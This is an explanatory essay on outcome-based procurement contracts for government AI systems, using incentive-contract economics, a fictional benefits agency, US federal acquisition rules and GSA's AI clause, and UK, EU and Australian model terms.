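# Outcome-based procurement contracts for safer government AI

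## How paying for outcomes changes what a vendor does

Under an outcome-based contract, some of the vendor's pay depends on measured results rather than on delivery or hours worked. *Outcome-Based Contracting* (Finkenstadt and Cummins, 2026), a paper for a US Navy research symposium, gives two precedents. Rolls-Royce sells upkeep of its aircraft engines on such terms, and Australia has bought naval ship maintenance on them. Public agencies that buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly pay for access, licences or labour, and they owe the same amount whether the system decides well or badly. Tying some of that money to error rates or incidents might make the systems safer, depending on how vendors respond. Economists have studied this question since about 1970 under the heading of incentive contracts.

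In most government AI deals, an agency buys a product that another company, the integrator, builds on a third company's AI model. The integrator usually signs the contract, so "the vendor" usually means the integrator. The third company, the model developer, trains the model and sells access to it. The people whose cases the system handles are not parties to the contract, so the vendor pays for their losses only if the agency writes those losses into the contract or a court intervenes.

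A fictional benefits agency pays $10 million a year for an AI system that screens 100,000 applications a year, or $100 per application. The contract allows one serious incident per 10,000 applications, or ten a year. It defines an incident as an event in which the system causes or nearly causes harm. A serious one might be a wrongful refusal that leaves an eligible family without income for a month.

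### Ways to pay

The agency could arrive at the same $10 million on several bases. What differs is how the vendor can increase its profit after signing.

| Basis of pay | How the bill reaches $10 million | What raises the vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 50,000 staff hours at $200 | Working more hours |
| Usage | 100,000 applications at $100 | More applications, less spent on each |
| Licence or subscription | A flat annual fee | Spending less on running the system |
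| Fixed price | An agreed sum for a specified service | Meeting the specification cheaply |
| Result | A fixed sum plus an amount that depends on measured results | Better measured results, where they earn more than they cost |

Real contracts mix payment methods, and US federal procurement rules attach conditions to each. AI providers now charge mainly by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), and *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) argues that both create bad incentives. Charging by the token rewards long-winded output, while a subscription rewards lowering quality to save on computing. Combining the two can be worse than using either alone. An integrator that charges the agency a flat fee but pays the developer by the token loses a little money every time it has the model double-check a refusal.

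Some providers now promote payment by result. In 2026 guidance cited by Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, Amazon suggests that a company using an AI agent for recruitment pay one fee per candidate successfully screened and another per hire. Neither fee falls when the agent turns good applicants away, so long as someone fills the post. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few AI providers come to dominate the market, only buyers with enough market power to set their own terms will get outcome pricing. A national government might have that power, but a county benefits office probably would not.

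### Paying on a signal of hidden work

The benefits agency can see the system's decisions, but it cannot easily see how many unusual cases the integrator's engineers tested before the last update, or whether a cheaper model now handles half the workload. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one party chooses how much care to take and bears the cost of that care, and the other party cannot observe the choice. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a recent case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced the decline to two design changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and one that set its default effort to a medium level. The changes were meant to save tokens and time. Customers noticed the worse results but had no direct way to observe the cut in effort.

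*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) lays out the standard model as a sequence. The agency and the vendor sign a contract. The vendor chooses its effort, which the agency cannot observe. Events outside the vendor's control then occur, a measured result appears, and the agency pays according to that signal.

In the simplest version, pay is a fixed sum s plus a share b of the measured result y:

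pay = s + b·y, where y = a + ε

Here a is the vendor's effort, in units of the value it creates, and ε is noise that averages zero and has variance σ². Effort a costs the vendor ½·c·a², so each further unit costs more than the last. Since the vendor keeps b of each extra dollar of result, it adds effort until the next unit costs b, and that happens at a = b/c. A larger share therefore buys more effort. It also makes the vendor's income swing with luck, and a vendor with risk aversion r counts the swing as a cost of ½·r·b²·σ². The joint gain to the two sides is the value of the effort minus both costs:

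b/c − b²/(2c) − ½·r·b²·σ²

The fixed sum s has dropped out, because it only moves money from one side to the other. The gain is largest when

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

The share of payment tied to outcomes should be smaller when the vendor is more averse to risk, when the cost of extra effort rises quickly, or when the outcome measure is noisier.

Suppose the benefits agency measures y as the money saved each year through fewer wrong decisions, in millions of dollars, against a baseline (the level of errors or harm expected without the vendor's system). Let c be 0.5, and suppose luck gives y a standard deviation of $1 million, so σ² is 1. Let r be 2, which describes a small, very cautious firm that would pay $1 million to avoid a gamble with that standard deviation. Then r·c·σ² is 1, and the best share is one half.

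| Share b | Value of effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $500,000 | $62,500 | $62,500 | $375,000 |
| 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If b is one half, the agency could set the fixed sum at $9.5 million and expect to pay $10 million in total. One standard deviation of bad luck would cost the vendor $500,000. Passing the whole value to the vendor would double its effort but eliminate the joint gain, because the vendor would need $1 million for carrying the risk. If the agency cuts the standard deviation to $500,000 through better measurement, the best share rises to 0.8 and the joint gain to $800,000. If the standard deviation is $2 million, the best share is 0.2 and the joint gain is $200,000.

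Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a test he first published in 1979 for choosing which signals to include in a payment formula. An additional signal is worth using if and only if it carries further information about what the agent did. In his example of burglary insurance, if precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the policyholder should pay a fixed deductible for the break-in and nothing that varies with the loss. For the benefits agency, this means paying on the number of wrongful refusals and leaving out the cost of each, unless the vendor's diligence also affects how fast it catches and reverses them. The same test supports comparing the agency with similar ones. If a change in benefit law pushes up errors everywhere, other agencies' error rates help to separate the effect of the vendor's work from that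 of the law.

Holmström also points out that, in this model, the buyer can severely punish results that are impossible for an agent who did the agreed work, since a diligent agent runs no risk of being penalized. Ordinary errors do not qualify, because even a careful vendor will have some. A refusal sent without a record of the human check that the contract requires comes much closer to qualifying.

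Saig and colleagues applied this approach to hidden model choice in an experiment summarised by Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen. A provider routes each task to one of three older OpenAI models, and the buyer cannot see which. The buyer can see the answer's length for free and can pay to check it against a reference answer from another model. The best contract the researchers could compute checks only short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that compares well and $0.03 for a long one without any check, leaving the buyer 14 percent better off than the nearest simpler contract. The figures come from a calculation on benchmark data that assumes the provider seeks profit, so they show that such a contract can exist but are weak evidence of how a real vendor would behave under it. The result suggests that an agency need not inspect every answer to pay based on quality.

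The risk part of the formula is less reliable than the rest. A large technology company can easily absorb a $500,000 swing, so its r is near zero and the formula gives b near 1, which means nearly full exposure. Gibbons says that risk aversion may matter less between firms than for individuals. The standard test is whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain settings, and *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds the evidence for this weak. Yet buyers rarely expose even big vendors to close to the full value of their work, which suggests that something besides risk keeps incentives low.

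### When the measure covers only part of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the fact that most jobs contain several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Paying for the measured task makes the agent work harder, but it also draws attention away from the other tasks. The paper's running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill basic skills instead.

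"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) includes a model of a home contractor whose work is partly measurable, such as finishing on time, and partly not, such as attention to detail. The customer cannot do without the unmeasured part. The contractor divides their attention between the two, and will put in a reasonable amount for a flat fee, because people will generally do some work without a bonus. Under these assumptions, the best contract has no incentive pay, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

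The benefits agency example shows how the proof works. Say the vendor has 40 engineers on the account, and the agency wants 20 of them making the system faster and 20 testing it for wrongful refusals. Under a flat fee, the vendor has no reason to prefer one split over another, so it can follow the agency's request. If the agency adds a bonus for speed, however small, the vendor moves all 40 engineers to speed because only that work earns extra money. If a fast system with no testing is worthless to the agency, the bonus has made the contract worthless too. A penalty for speed also fails, since it moves all 40 engineers to testing.

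Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that deadline clauses are common in commercial construction and rare in home remodelling, where delays hurt just as much, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a contractor can't earn a deadline bonus by doing worse work. They acknowledge that the reason could instead be that homeowners keep changing their plans, which voids any deadline.

Real vendors do not move all their staff for a token bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom have a milder version, in which the tasks compete only partly. Call the value to the agency of one more unit of speed work B₁ and of safety work B₂, and let k stand for how much an extra unit of speed work raises the cost of safety work. If both tasks have the same cost c as before, and the agency can measure only speed, the best share on speed is

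b = (B₁ − B₂·k/c) / (1 + r·σ²·(c − k²/c))

With c at 0.5, r at 2, σ² at 1, and both kinds of work worth the same (B₁ = B₂ = 1), the share is one half if the tasks do not compete (k = 0), as in the simple model. If they compete moderately (k = 0.25), it falls to 0.29. If, at that same k, safety work is worth twice as much as speed work, the share falls to zero, and the agency should pay nothing for speed even though speed is useful and measurable. If safety work is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative share, but the share in practice is still zero because any vendor can slow down without effort. The tasks can also help each other. For example, better case logs might make the system faster to run and its mistakes easier to find. With k at −0.25 and equal values, the share rises to 0.86.

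All of this assumes that the vendor does some safety work unprompted, out of professional habit or concern for its reputation. If a vendor does none, a speed bonus can't draw effort away from safety, so there is less reason to avoid the bonus, but also less reason to hire that vendor.

Holmström's views on incentives inside firms have changed a lot. As a young planner at a Finnish conglomerate, he tried to bring market pricing into the allocation of investment funds, an attempt he calls a failure in his Nobel lecture. He now holds that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and cites the Wells Fargo managers who sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses. In remarks that MIT Sloan reported, he also suggested that excessive rewards for output may have led to compromises on safety in the case of the Gulf oil spill. His strongest warnings concern employees, however,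 and he and Milgrom predict stronger incentives for an independent company that owns its own assets. For example, owners of fast-food franchises keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit.

In the multitask model, the agency can also address the problem without finding a better bonus. It can restrict what the vendor may do, for instance by requiring a minimum number of human reviews, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect buyers to rely on such rules where performance is hard to assess. Or it can split the job. They find it best to give the easily measured tasks to one agent, paid on results, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, paid mostly a flat fee. The benefits agency could pay the integrator for throughput and hire a separate firm, at a fixed price, to look for wrongful refusals. That firm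 would have no bonus for speed, but the integrator would still need some reason to fix the problems it found.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

It is tempting to think that the cure is a more accurate measure. The economist George Baker, whose argument Gibbons sets out, showed why accuracy is not enough. Let the agency's true benefit depend on two kinds of vendor effort, with weights f₁ and f₂, and let the performance measure depend on the same two with weights g₁ and g₂. Assume away risk aversion and let the two efforts have separate costs, so that they do not compete for attention. The best share is then

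b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

If the two sets of weights are treated as arrows, this equals the ratio of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Paying on the measure is nearly as good as paying on the benefit itself if the arrows point the same way, and useless if they are at right angles. The formula does not include the noise in the measure.

Suppose a unit of speed work is worth $100,000 to the benefits agency, a unit of safety work is worth $300,000, and n units of either cost the vendor n² times $50,000. The ideal is one unit of speed work and three of safety work, for a net gain of $500,000. If the agency pays only for processing time, which it reads from system timestamps without error, its best option is to pay $100,000 per unit of speed work. The vendor then supplies one unit of speed work and no safety work, and the net gain is $50,000, a tenth of the ideal.

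The alternative to the perfect clock is an audit score that rises by one point for each unit of speed work and two for each unit of safety work, but also depends a good deal on luck. At the best rate, $140,000 a point, the vendor supplies 1.4 units of speed work and 2.8 of safety work, and the net gain is $490,000. A vendor that disliked risk would want extra pay for the luck in the audit, which would reduce that gain. The perfect clock would become the better choice only if the extra pay took almost all of the $490,000.

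Correlation is a poor guide to which measures a contract should pay for. In a recession, applications surge, queues lengthen and wrongful refusals rise together, so an agency's records may show a close link between longer processing times and worse decisions for years. Because outside events drive both, the correlation doesn't imply that a vendor who speeds up the queue will make better decisions, and one who does it by skipping checks will make worse ones. In *Inside Organizations*, Gibbons (2009) treats this distortion as the basic reason that pay-for-performance is imperfect, without appealing to risk.

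The F-35 fighter programme paid incentive fees that were both badly drafted and tied to the wrong outcome. Finkenstadt and Cummins, drawing on a September 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describe fees that depended on delivering aircraft on time. The programme paid hundreds of millions of dollars in these fees while engines and aircraft came consistently late, because a delivery up to 60 days late still earned part of the fee. By July 2024 it had begun provisionally accepting aircraft without combat-capable software, and it accepted 174 of them. In early 2025 about 52 percent of the F-35A fleet was fit for missions, against a target of 80 percent. The lax deadline was a drafting fault that a stricter one would have fixed. But the programme also had Baker's problem, because it paid for delivery dates when the buyer wanted aircraft that could fight, and a stricter deadline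 would not have changed that.

Rolls-Royce's "Power by the Hour" engine contracts are the usual counterexample. A 2012 analysis of 305 engines by Guajardo and colleagues, cited by Finkenstadt and Cummins, associated the outcome-based terms with reliability 25 to 40 percent higher than under traditional contracts. Customers mostly want engine upkeep to keep engines in service, so these contracts pay for something close to what the customer wants. Benefits decisions have no such convenient measure. An agency knows within seconds that a decision has been issued, but it may take months and an appeal to learn that the decision was wrong.

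### Quality that the contract cannot specify

Even an agency that picks its measures well will leave things out of a contract, because it cannot foresee everything that will matter. Economists call such a contract incomplete. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) use this idea in *The Proper Scope of Government* to analyze when a government should contract out a service. In their model, the provider can work on cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or on raising quality, which usually raises costs. The contract is vague enough that neither change breaches it. Their main application is prisons, where a private operator can save money by hiring fewer or cheaper guards.

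In their account, the important factor is who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A private contractor that controls the facility can cut costs without permission and keep the savings. To get paid for an improvement, it must renegotiate with the government, and the model assumes the two sides split the gain equally.

For example, the benefits agency's vendor, working for a plain fixed price, might find a way to drop a second review of refusals. The change would save $400,000, cost $200,000 to engineer, and do $300,000 of harm to applicants in ways the contract doesn't mention, for an overall loss of $100,000. The vendor would make $200,000, so it would go ahead. The vendor might also have an idea for explaining refusals in plain language. This would cost $200,000 to develop and be worth $300,000 to the agency and its applicants after running costs, for an overall gain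 of $100,000. But the vendor would receive only half of the $300,000, which is less than the development cost, so it would drop the idea.

A government employee running the same service would have weaker reasons to cut costs or improve quality, since either change needs the government's approval and the employee keeps only a fraction of the gain. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is generally cheaper and can be better or worse in quality. The more damage a provider could do by cutting costs in ways the contract doesn't cover, the stronger the case for keeping the service in-house. On that reasoning, an agency should be more willing to contract out the sorting of incoming documents than the refusal of benefits.

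Paying for results narrows the gap only where the agency can name the harm in advance and prove it afterwards. If wrongful refusals reduce the vendor's pay, the vendor may keep the second review because dropping it would be expensive. But the vendor loses no pay for harms that nobody listed, such as letters so confusing that eligible people give up. Paying for results can even widen the gap, because a vendor under pressure to reduce the listed harms has more reason to save money on preventing the others.

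Because the trouble comes from the vendor's control over unforeseen changes, the agency can bargain for some of that control. It could require its own approval before the integrator swaps the underlying model, lowers the threshold for sending a case to a human, or removes a check. The drawback is that the vendor then has less reason to look for savings, including harmless ones. The prospect of renewal also gives the vendor a reason to maintain quality that the contract doesn't describe, because an agency choosing its next vendor can act on what it saw but could never prove in court. This incentive depends on the agency's ability to leave, so it is weak when the vendor holds all the case data and knows there is no other bidder.

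## What procurement rules allow in an AI contract

US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a common rulebook that the FAR Council maintains. The current FAR lets an agency tie part of a vendor's pay to wrongful refusals or any other measured harm. No rule requires this, and a flat price is easier to get approved.

The council has been rewriting the whole rulebook since 2025. In the meantime, agencies apply interim texts called "class deviations" in place of the codified regulation. Most of the rules below are class deviations, so they bind contracting officers now but could change when the formal rules are issued.

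### Fixed prices by default

Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, made fixed-price contracts the default in April 2026. It targets cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays a contractor's allowable costs and often a profit on top. Agencies committed about $120 billion to such contracts for consulting alone in fiscal year 2024. The order's definition of fixed-price includes the types listed in the FAR and "contracts that tie profit to performance-based metrics when appropriate". That wording easily covers a fee that depends on an incident rate. However, the order doesn't mention AI or safety, and the benefits it describes are predictable costs and timely delivery.

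*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, a June 2026 memorandum by four senior procurement officials (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), supplies model text for FAR Part 16, which governs types of contract. Under this text, an agency head must approve a written justification before the agency uses a contract that is not fixed-price and is worth $100 million or more at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at Homeland Security, or $10 million anywhere else. Research and development contracts and emergency purchases are exempt.

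Under the same model text, fixed-price incentive contracts "based solely on factors other than cost" need no such justification. They do still need a determination, signed by the head of the contracting activity (the senior official in charge of an agency's buying office), that an incentive serves the government's interest. For the benefits agency's $10 million contract, the choice of payment method has these consequences:

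| How the agency pays | Agency head's approval | Other approvals or records |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 staff hours at $200 | Required | A ceiling price, and a further approval if the contract can run past three years |
| A flat $10 million | Not required | No explanation of the contract type |
| A fixed sum plus a fee tied to the incident rate | Not required | Signed determination |
| A fixed sum plus a share of the vendor's cost savings | The text does not settle it | Signed determination |

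In the first row, the order requires the agency head's approval for contracts above $10 million, while the model text requires it for contracts of $10 million or more. The benefits agency's contract is exactly $10 million, so it needs that approval only under the model text.

The third row may also require more paperwork. When a contract is not firm-fixed-price, Part 16 requires the contracting officer to record why, assess whether the agency has enough staff to administer it, and describe how the agency will move to a firm fixed price in later purchases. The agency would therefore have to plan how to stop using an incident fee even if it worked well. Before the rewrite, the FAR included an explicit rule that a firm-fixed-price contract kept that status when the agency added an incentive based only on non-cost factors. An agency that still reads the rules that way can avoid this paperwork,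 but a careful drafter would settle the point with agency lawyers before issuing the solicitation.

The FAR also permits an award fee, which the agency grants on its own judgement after reviewing the work rather than by formula. The agency could use this fee to account for harms that no one listed in advance, such as the confusing letters we would expect if Hart and colleagues are right. Rhodes and colleagues exempt award fees from the agency head's approval on the same terms, but the agency must write an award-fee plan and show that the contract suits this kind of fee.

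The new rules fit less well with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to split the job, which here would mean paying a separate firm a flat fee to search for wrongful refusals. If the agency buys that search as a set amount of effort on work it can describe only in general terms, the model text groups it with hourly contracts, even though the price is fixed. The approval thresholds are high enough that only a large audit contract would need approval.

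Fixed prices also shift risk to the vendor. According to an article in the National Law Review, the revised Part 16 narrows the use of economic price adjustments, which let a fixed price move with outside costs. If the model developer raises its price halfway through the year, the integrator may have to absorb the increase, which it could do by sending more applications to a cheaper model.

Agencies can apply the new text to older contracts too. The executive order told each agency to try to renegotiate its ten largest non-fixed-price contracts within 90 days. Rhodes and colleagues extend the justification requirement to existing contracts with at least 18 months left to run on 15 July 2026. An agency that pays for AI work by the hour could therefore use a renegotiation to add an incident fee.

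The FAR Council published a proposed rule covering Part 16 on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), the proposals give no date for final rules, but the short comment period suggests the council intends to move quickly.

### Measurable standards without a price

FAR Part 37 covers services. Under the version rewritten in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, agencies must use performance-based acquisition "to the maximum extent practicable", which means stating the required result and leaving the method to the vendor. Agencies must prefer a firm-fixed-price performance-based contract, then a performance-based contract on other terms, and only then one that is not performance-based. A statute sets this order, so the FAR Council cannot drop it.

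Every performance-based contract needs a performance work statement, which sets out the required outcome and, as far as practicable, "meaningful and measurable performance standards". The agency can write the statement or let bidders propose one in response to its objectives. If bidders propose the standards, the agency must check that they meet its needs, decide how to assess performance against them, and write both the standards and the assessment method into the contract. The benefits agency could meet these requirements by setting a standard of no more than one serious incident per 10,000 applications and checking compliance through a monthly review of refused cases.

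Part 37 does not require a vendor's pay to depend on whether it meets the contract's performance standards. Before the rewrite, Part 37 called for performance incentives, where appropriate, matched to those standards, but the new text drops that line. A contract can now set a strict limit on wrongful refusals and satisfy Part 37 while paying the same $10 million whether the vendor causes five wrongful refusals or fifty. The agency would still have the ordinary remedies for breach, but these are slow, and agencies tend to save them for serious failures.

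Part 37 also makes it harder for an agency to restrict the vendor's methods, which Holmstrom and Milgrom expect buyers to do where results are hard to measure. A performance work statement must describe the outcome "rather than 'how' that outcome is to be achieved". The agency can probably still require a human check on each refusal through a security or oversight term elsewhere in the contract, but the standard form discourages it.

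Part 37 applies to service contracts, which it defines as contracts that directly engage the contractor's time and effort to perform a task rather than to supply an item. A contract with an integrator to screen applications fits this definition well. A contract for only a chatbot subscription looks more like a supply, so Part 37's preference for measurable standards may not apply to it.

Part 37 also bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions. Agencies must assign enough qualified staff to give special oversight to contracts for recommendations or analyses that can influence government decisions. These rules affect who is responsible for the outcome, because if the vendor's system recommends a refusal and an official signs it, the vendor can argue that the official caused any wrongful refusal.

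### The budget office's AI memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that oversees agency spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-22 on AI purchases in April 2025. The memo recommends performance-based techniques for AI contracts and tells agencies to guard against dependence on a single vendor. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. For high-impact uses, which can include decisions on benefits, the contract must let the agency carry out the risk practices in a companion memo, M-25-21, such as testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

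M-25-22 gives the benefits agency most of what it needs to measure wrongful refusals. The vendor would find it hard to deny access for monitoring that the agency must do. But the memo contains no formula, default percentage or model clause for linking price to the monitoring results.

OMB's next memo on AI purchases, M-26-04 of December 2025, implemented a July 2025 executive order. The order allows agencies to buy large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) only if the models follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also told agencies to make vendors pay decommissioning costs when an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms. So the first specific financial penalty that federal policy attached to AI output concerned political bias, and it applied only when the agency terminated the contract.

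### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, so its standard terms reach much of the government. In March 2026 it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that contracting officers would have had to insert in every contract for AI capabilities. Industry objected strongly, and a narrower draft followed in June. GSA issued the final version, numbered 552.239-7001, as a class deviation at the end of September, with its use mandatory from 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow, but GSA has set no date.

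Several of the final terms differ from the June draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a news report, sets out the main changes. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the draft's reach through the supply chain.

| Term | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
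|---|---|---|
| Contractors' own use of AI | Covered in some cases | Generally outside the clause |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the performance problem | At any time |
| Subcontractors covered | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Those that handle government data |
| Vetting of subcontractors | Due diligence | Best efforts |
| Content of answers | No partisan or ideological judgements built in | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |

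GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product such as a chatbot or agent in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses an LLM only on its internal systems. The clause would not cover a benefits screening system that runs on an older statistical model, even if that system made more mistakes than an LLM would.

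The deviation binds GSA's contracting offices. The clause would apply to the benefits agency if it ordered through GSA, but not automatically if it ran its own competition. GSA's procurement chief lets contracting officers decide whether to change contracts already in force, but they must offer the vendor something in return (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

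The vendor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases biased output, decreases safety guardrails, or makes the system less accurate or less capable. The benefits agency's system handles about 820 applications in 72 hours and about 1,900 in seven days, so a weakened system could process that many before the vendor had to notify the agency.

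A wrongful refusal doesn't in itself violate the clause, which is mainly about protecting data. If the system wrongly refused 40 families this year instead of the permitted ten, and nothing about the system had changed, neither deadline would start. The seven-day rule is still valuable because it gives the agency a contractual right to learn about the hidden changes that worry economists, such as an integrator's switch to a cheaper model. But the rule covers such a switch only if it makes the system materially worse, and the integrator is the first to judge whether it does. As Will describes it, the rule gives the agency notice of a change but no power to veto it. An agency that wants the right to approve model changes needs a separate term.

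**Accuracy and testing.** The vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritizes accuracy and indicates uncertainty. This is a standard of conduct, so a vendor that tested carefully could meet it even if the model had a high error rate. The government may also run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses.

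Testing rights are the part of the clause closest to an outcome measure, since the agency could use the same tests to decide whether the vendor earns a fee. But a test score can determine payment only if both sides know in advance what counts as a pass. Some critics think the remaining language on ideology does not meet this condition. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she does not know exactly what that wording means. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" language as a sign that the requirement had been unworkable, both technically and as a contract term. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to those principles if the government asks for them.

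The government can suspend use of the model at any time, without waiting for a dispute over fault to end. Neither Will nor Wiley Rein describes a term that stops payment during a suspension. If the benefits agency pays a flat annual fee and suspends the system for a month, it could owe about $833,000 for a service it isn't using, unless its contract provides otherwise.

If the government terminates for cause, the vendor must cover decommissioning costs, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected task or delivery order. On a $10 million order, the vendor would owe at most $2.5 million. If removing the system and moving its cases elsewhere cost $4 million, the agency would pay the other $1.5 million. An agency that bought the same service through four quarterly orders of $2.5 million, and terminated only one, could recover no more than $625,000. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI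 Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's note on the June draft, reports that the draft introduced the idea of a cap, along with written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination.

This liability is the clearest financial term in the clause, but it applies only if the agency terminates the contract. Until then, a vendor owes nothing, whether the vendor has had 11 serious incidents or 50. An agency that depends on the system will hesitate to terminate, and the vendor knows it. The liability therefore has its strongest effect on vendors that are easy to replace. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. If the group is right, fewer companies would bid, which would weaken the threat of termination further.

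**Subcontractors.** The clause is weaker if it doesn't reach the company that trained the model. The integrator must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM if they handle government data. Nvidia, the chip maker, had argued in its comments that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final text largely takes that position. The clause covers a developer that runs its model on its own servers and receives applicants' records, but probably not one that publishes its model's weights (the numerical values learned in training) for the integrator to run in-house, because that developer never handles the data.

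That line makes sense for a clause about data, since a company that never holds applicants' records cannot leak them. It suits safety less well, because a flaw that the developer trained into the model can cause wrongful refusals wherever the model runs. The integrator remains responsible for the whole clause, but it may have neither the means to fix the flaw nor a contractual right to make the developer fix it.

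The clause does override conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements, but this is of limited help for outcome payments. A standard disclaimer of liability for wrong answers may survive, because the clause contains no promise about error rates that would conflict with it. The override is also relevant to a separate dispute over how far vendors may limit the government's use of their models.

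An agency could easily add payment terms to the clause. It could tie part of the fee to the government's own test results, stop the flat fee during a suspension, and make a late seven-day notice grounds for withholding payment. The FAR permits all of these terms, but the benefits agency would have to write them. Some defence and energy contracts already reduce a contractor's fee for safety failures, under rules specific to those contracts.

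### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Of the three, the UK comes closest to requiring measured outcomes. Under its Procurement Act 2023, a public authority that signs a contract worth more than £5 million must normally set and publish at least three key performance indicators. At least once a year, it must assess the supplier against them and publish the result, rated from good to inadequate. The Act exempts some kinds of contract, and an authority can skip the indicators if it judges that they could not appropriately measure the supplier's performance. A contract the size of the benefits agency's would be above £5 million.

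Publishing performance ratings gives suppliers a reason to perform well even when their fee is flat. Authorities can also exclude suppliers from later competitions for serious breach or persistent poor performance, so a supplier with a bad record can lose business with authorities it has never worked for. This strengthens the incentive from future contracts, which is weak when only one agency knows how a supplier behaved. It also gives suppliers more reason to dispute a poor rating, and an authority with few lawyers may give a better one to avoid the dispute.

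The Act lets the authority choose the indicators. The benefits agency could comply by publishing processing time, system availability and speed of response to complaints, without ever publishing a figure for wrongful refusals. Published indicators can draw a supplier's effort away from safety work, as a bonus can, if the supplier cares about its rating and safety work doesn't affect that rating.

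A network of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, has prepared model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI in the EU. The 2025 edition has a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. The full version requires the supplier to run a risk management system, keep records, support human oversight, and meet accuracy levels that the parties set out in an annex.

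The annex is a good place for an incident limit, and a buyer could copy the figure into a payment schedule. But the clauses are voluntary, and they deliberately leave payment, liability and acceptance to the main contract. A buyer who attaches them to a standard software agreement may get detailed accuracy duties but only that agreement's usual low cap on damages.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology purchases, publishes similar model clauses for AI. One set applies when a supplier uses AI to do its work for the government, as when a consultancy drafts reports with a chatbot. Another applies when the government buys an AI system. The clauses cover matters such as permission to use AI, records, testing and human oversight, and the buyer adds them to a larger contract that sets the price. The first set covers AI that a contractor uses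 only internally, which the GSA clause generally leaves out. At a benefits agency, that could include a chatbot that an integrator's staff use to decide which refusals to review again.

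## Deciding whether an agency can use outcome payments

Procurement rules let an agency tie payment to an incident rate in most AI service contracts, but for many purchases this would do no good. In those cases, the agency would do better to pay a flat fee and protect the public in other ways.

### Five tests

The agency must be able to detect the harm while the contract is running. A wrongful refusal leaves a trace, because the family can appeal and a reviewer can reopen the file. But if appeals take six months, a one-year contract will end before the agency learns of most wrongful refusals made in the second half of the year. Other harms leave no trace, such as when eligible people give up on a confusing form.

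The vendor also needs enough influence over the result that a careful vendor would have a clearly lower incident rate than a careless one. At the benefits agency, wrongful refusals can come from missing documents, late policy guidance, or officials who sign without reading. If the vendor has too little influence, its fee depends largely on chance, and it will raise its price to cover the risk.

An agency also needs enough cases for the outcomes to reflect the vendor's performance. Under the benefits agency's limit of one serious incident per 10,000 applications, a county office with 2,000 applications a year would expect one serious incident every five years from a vendor exactly at the limit. The vendor's fee in any single year would depend almost entirely on luck.

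An agency that cannot audit the results will have to base the vendor's pay on the vendor's own incident reports. Auditing requires both access to the records and staff who can tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one. The testing rights in GSA's AI clause help with access but do not provide the staff.

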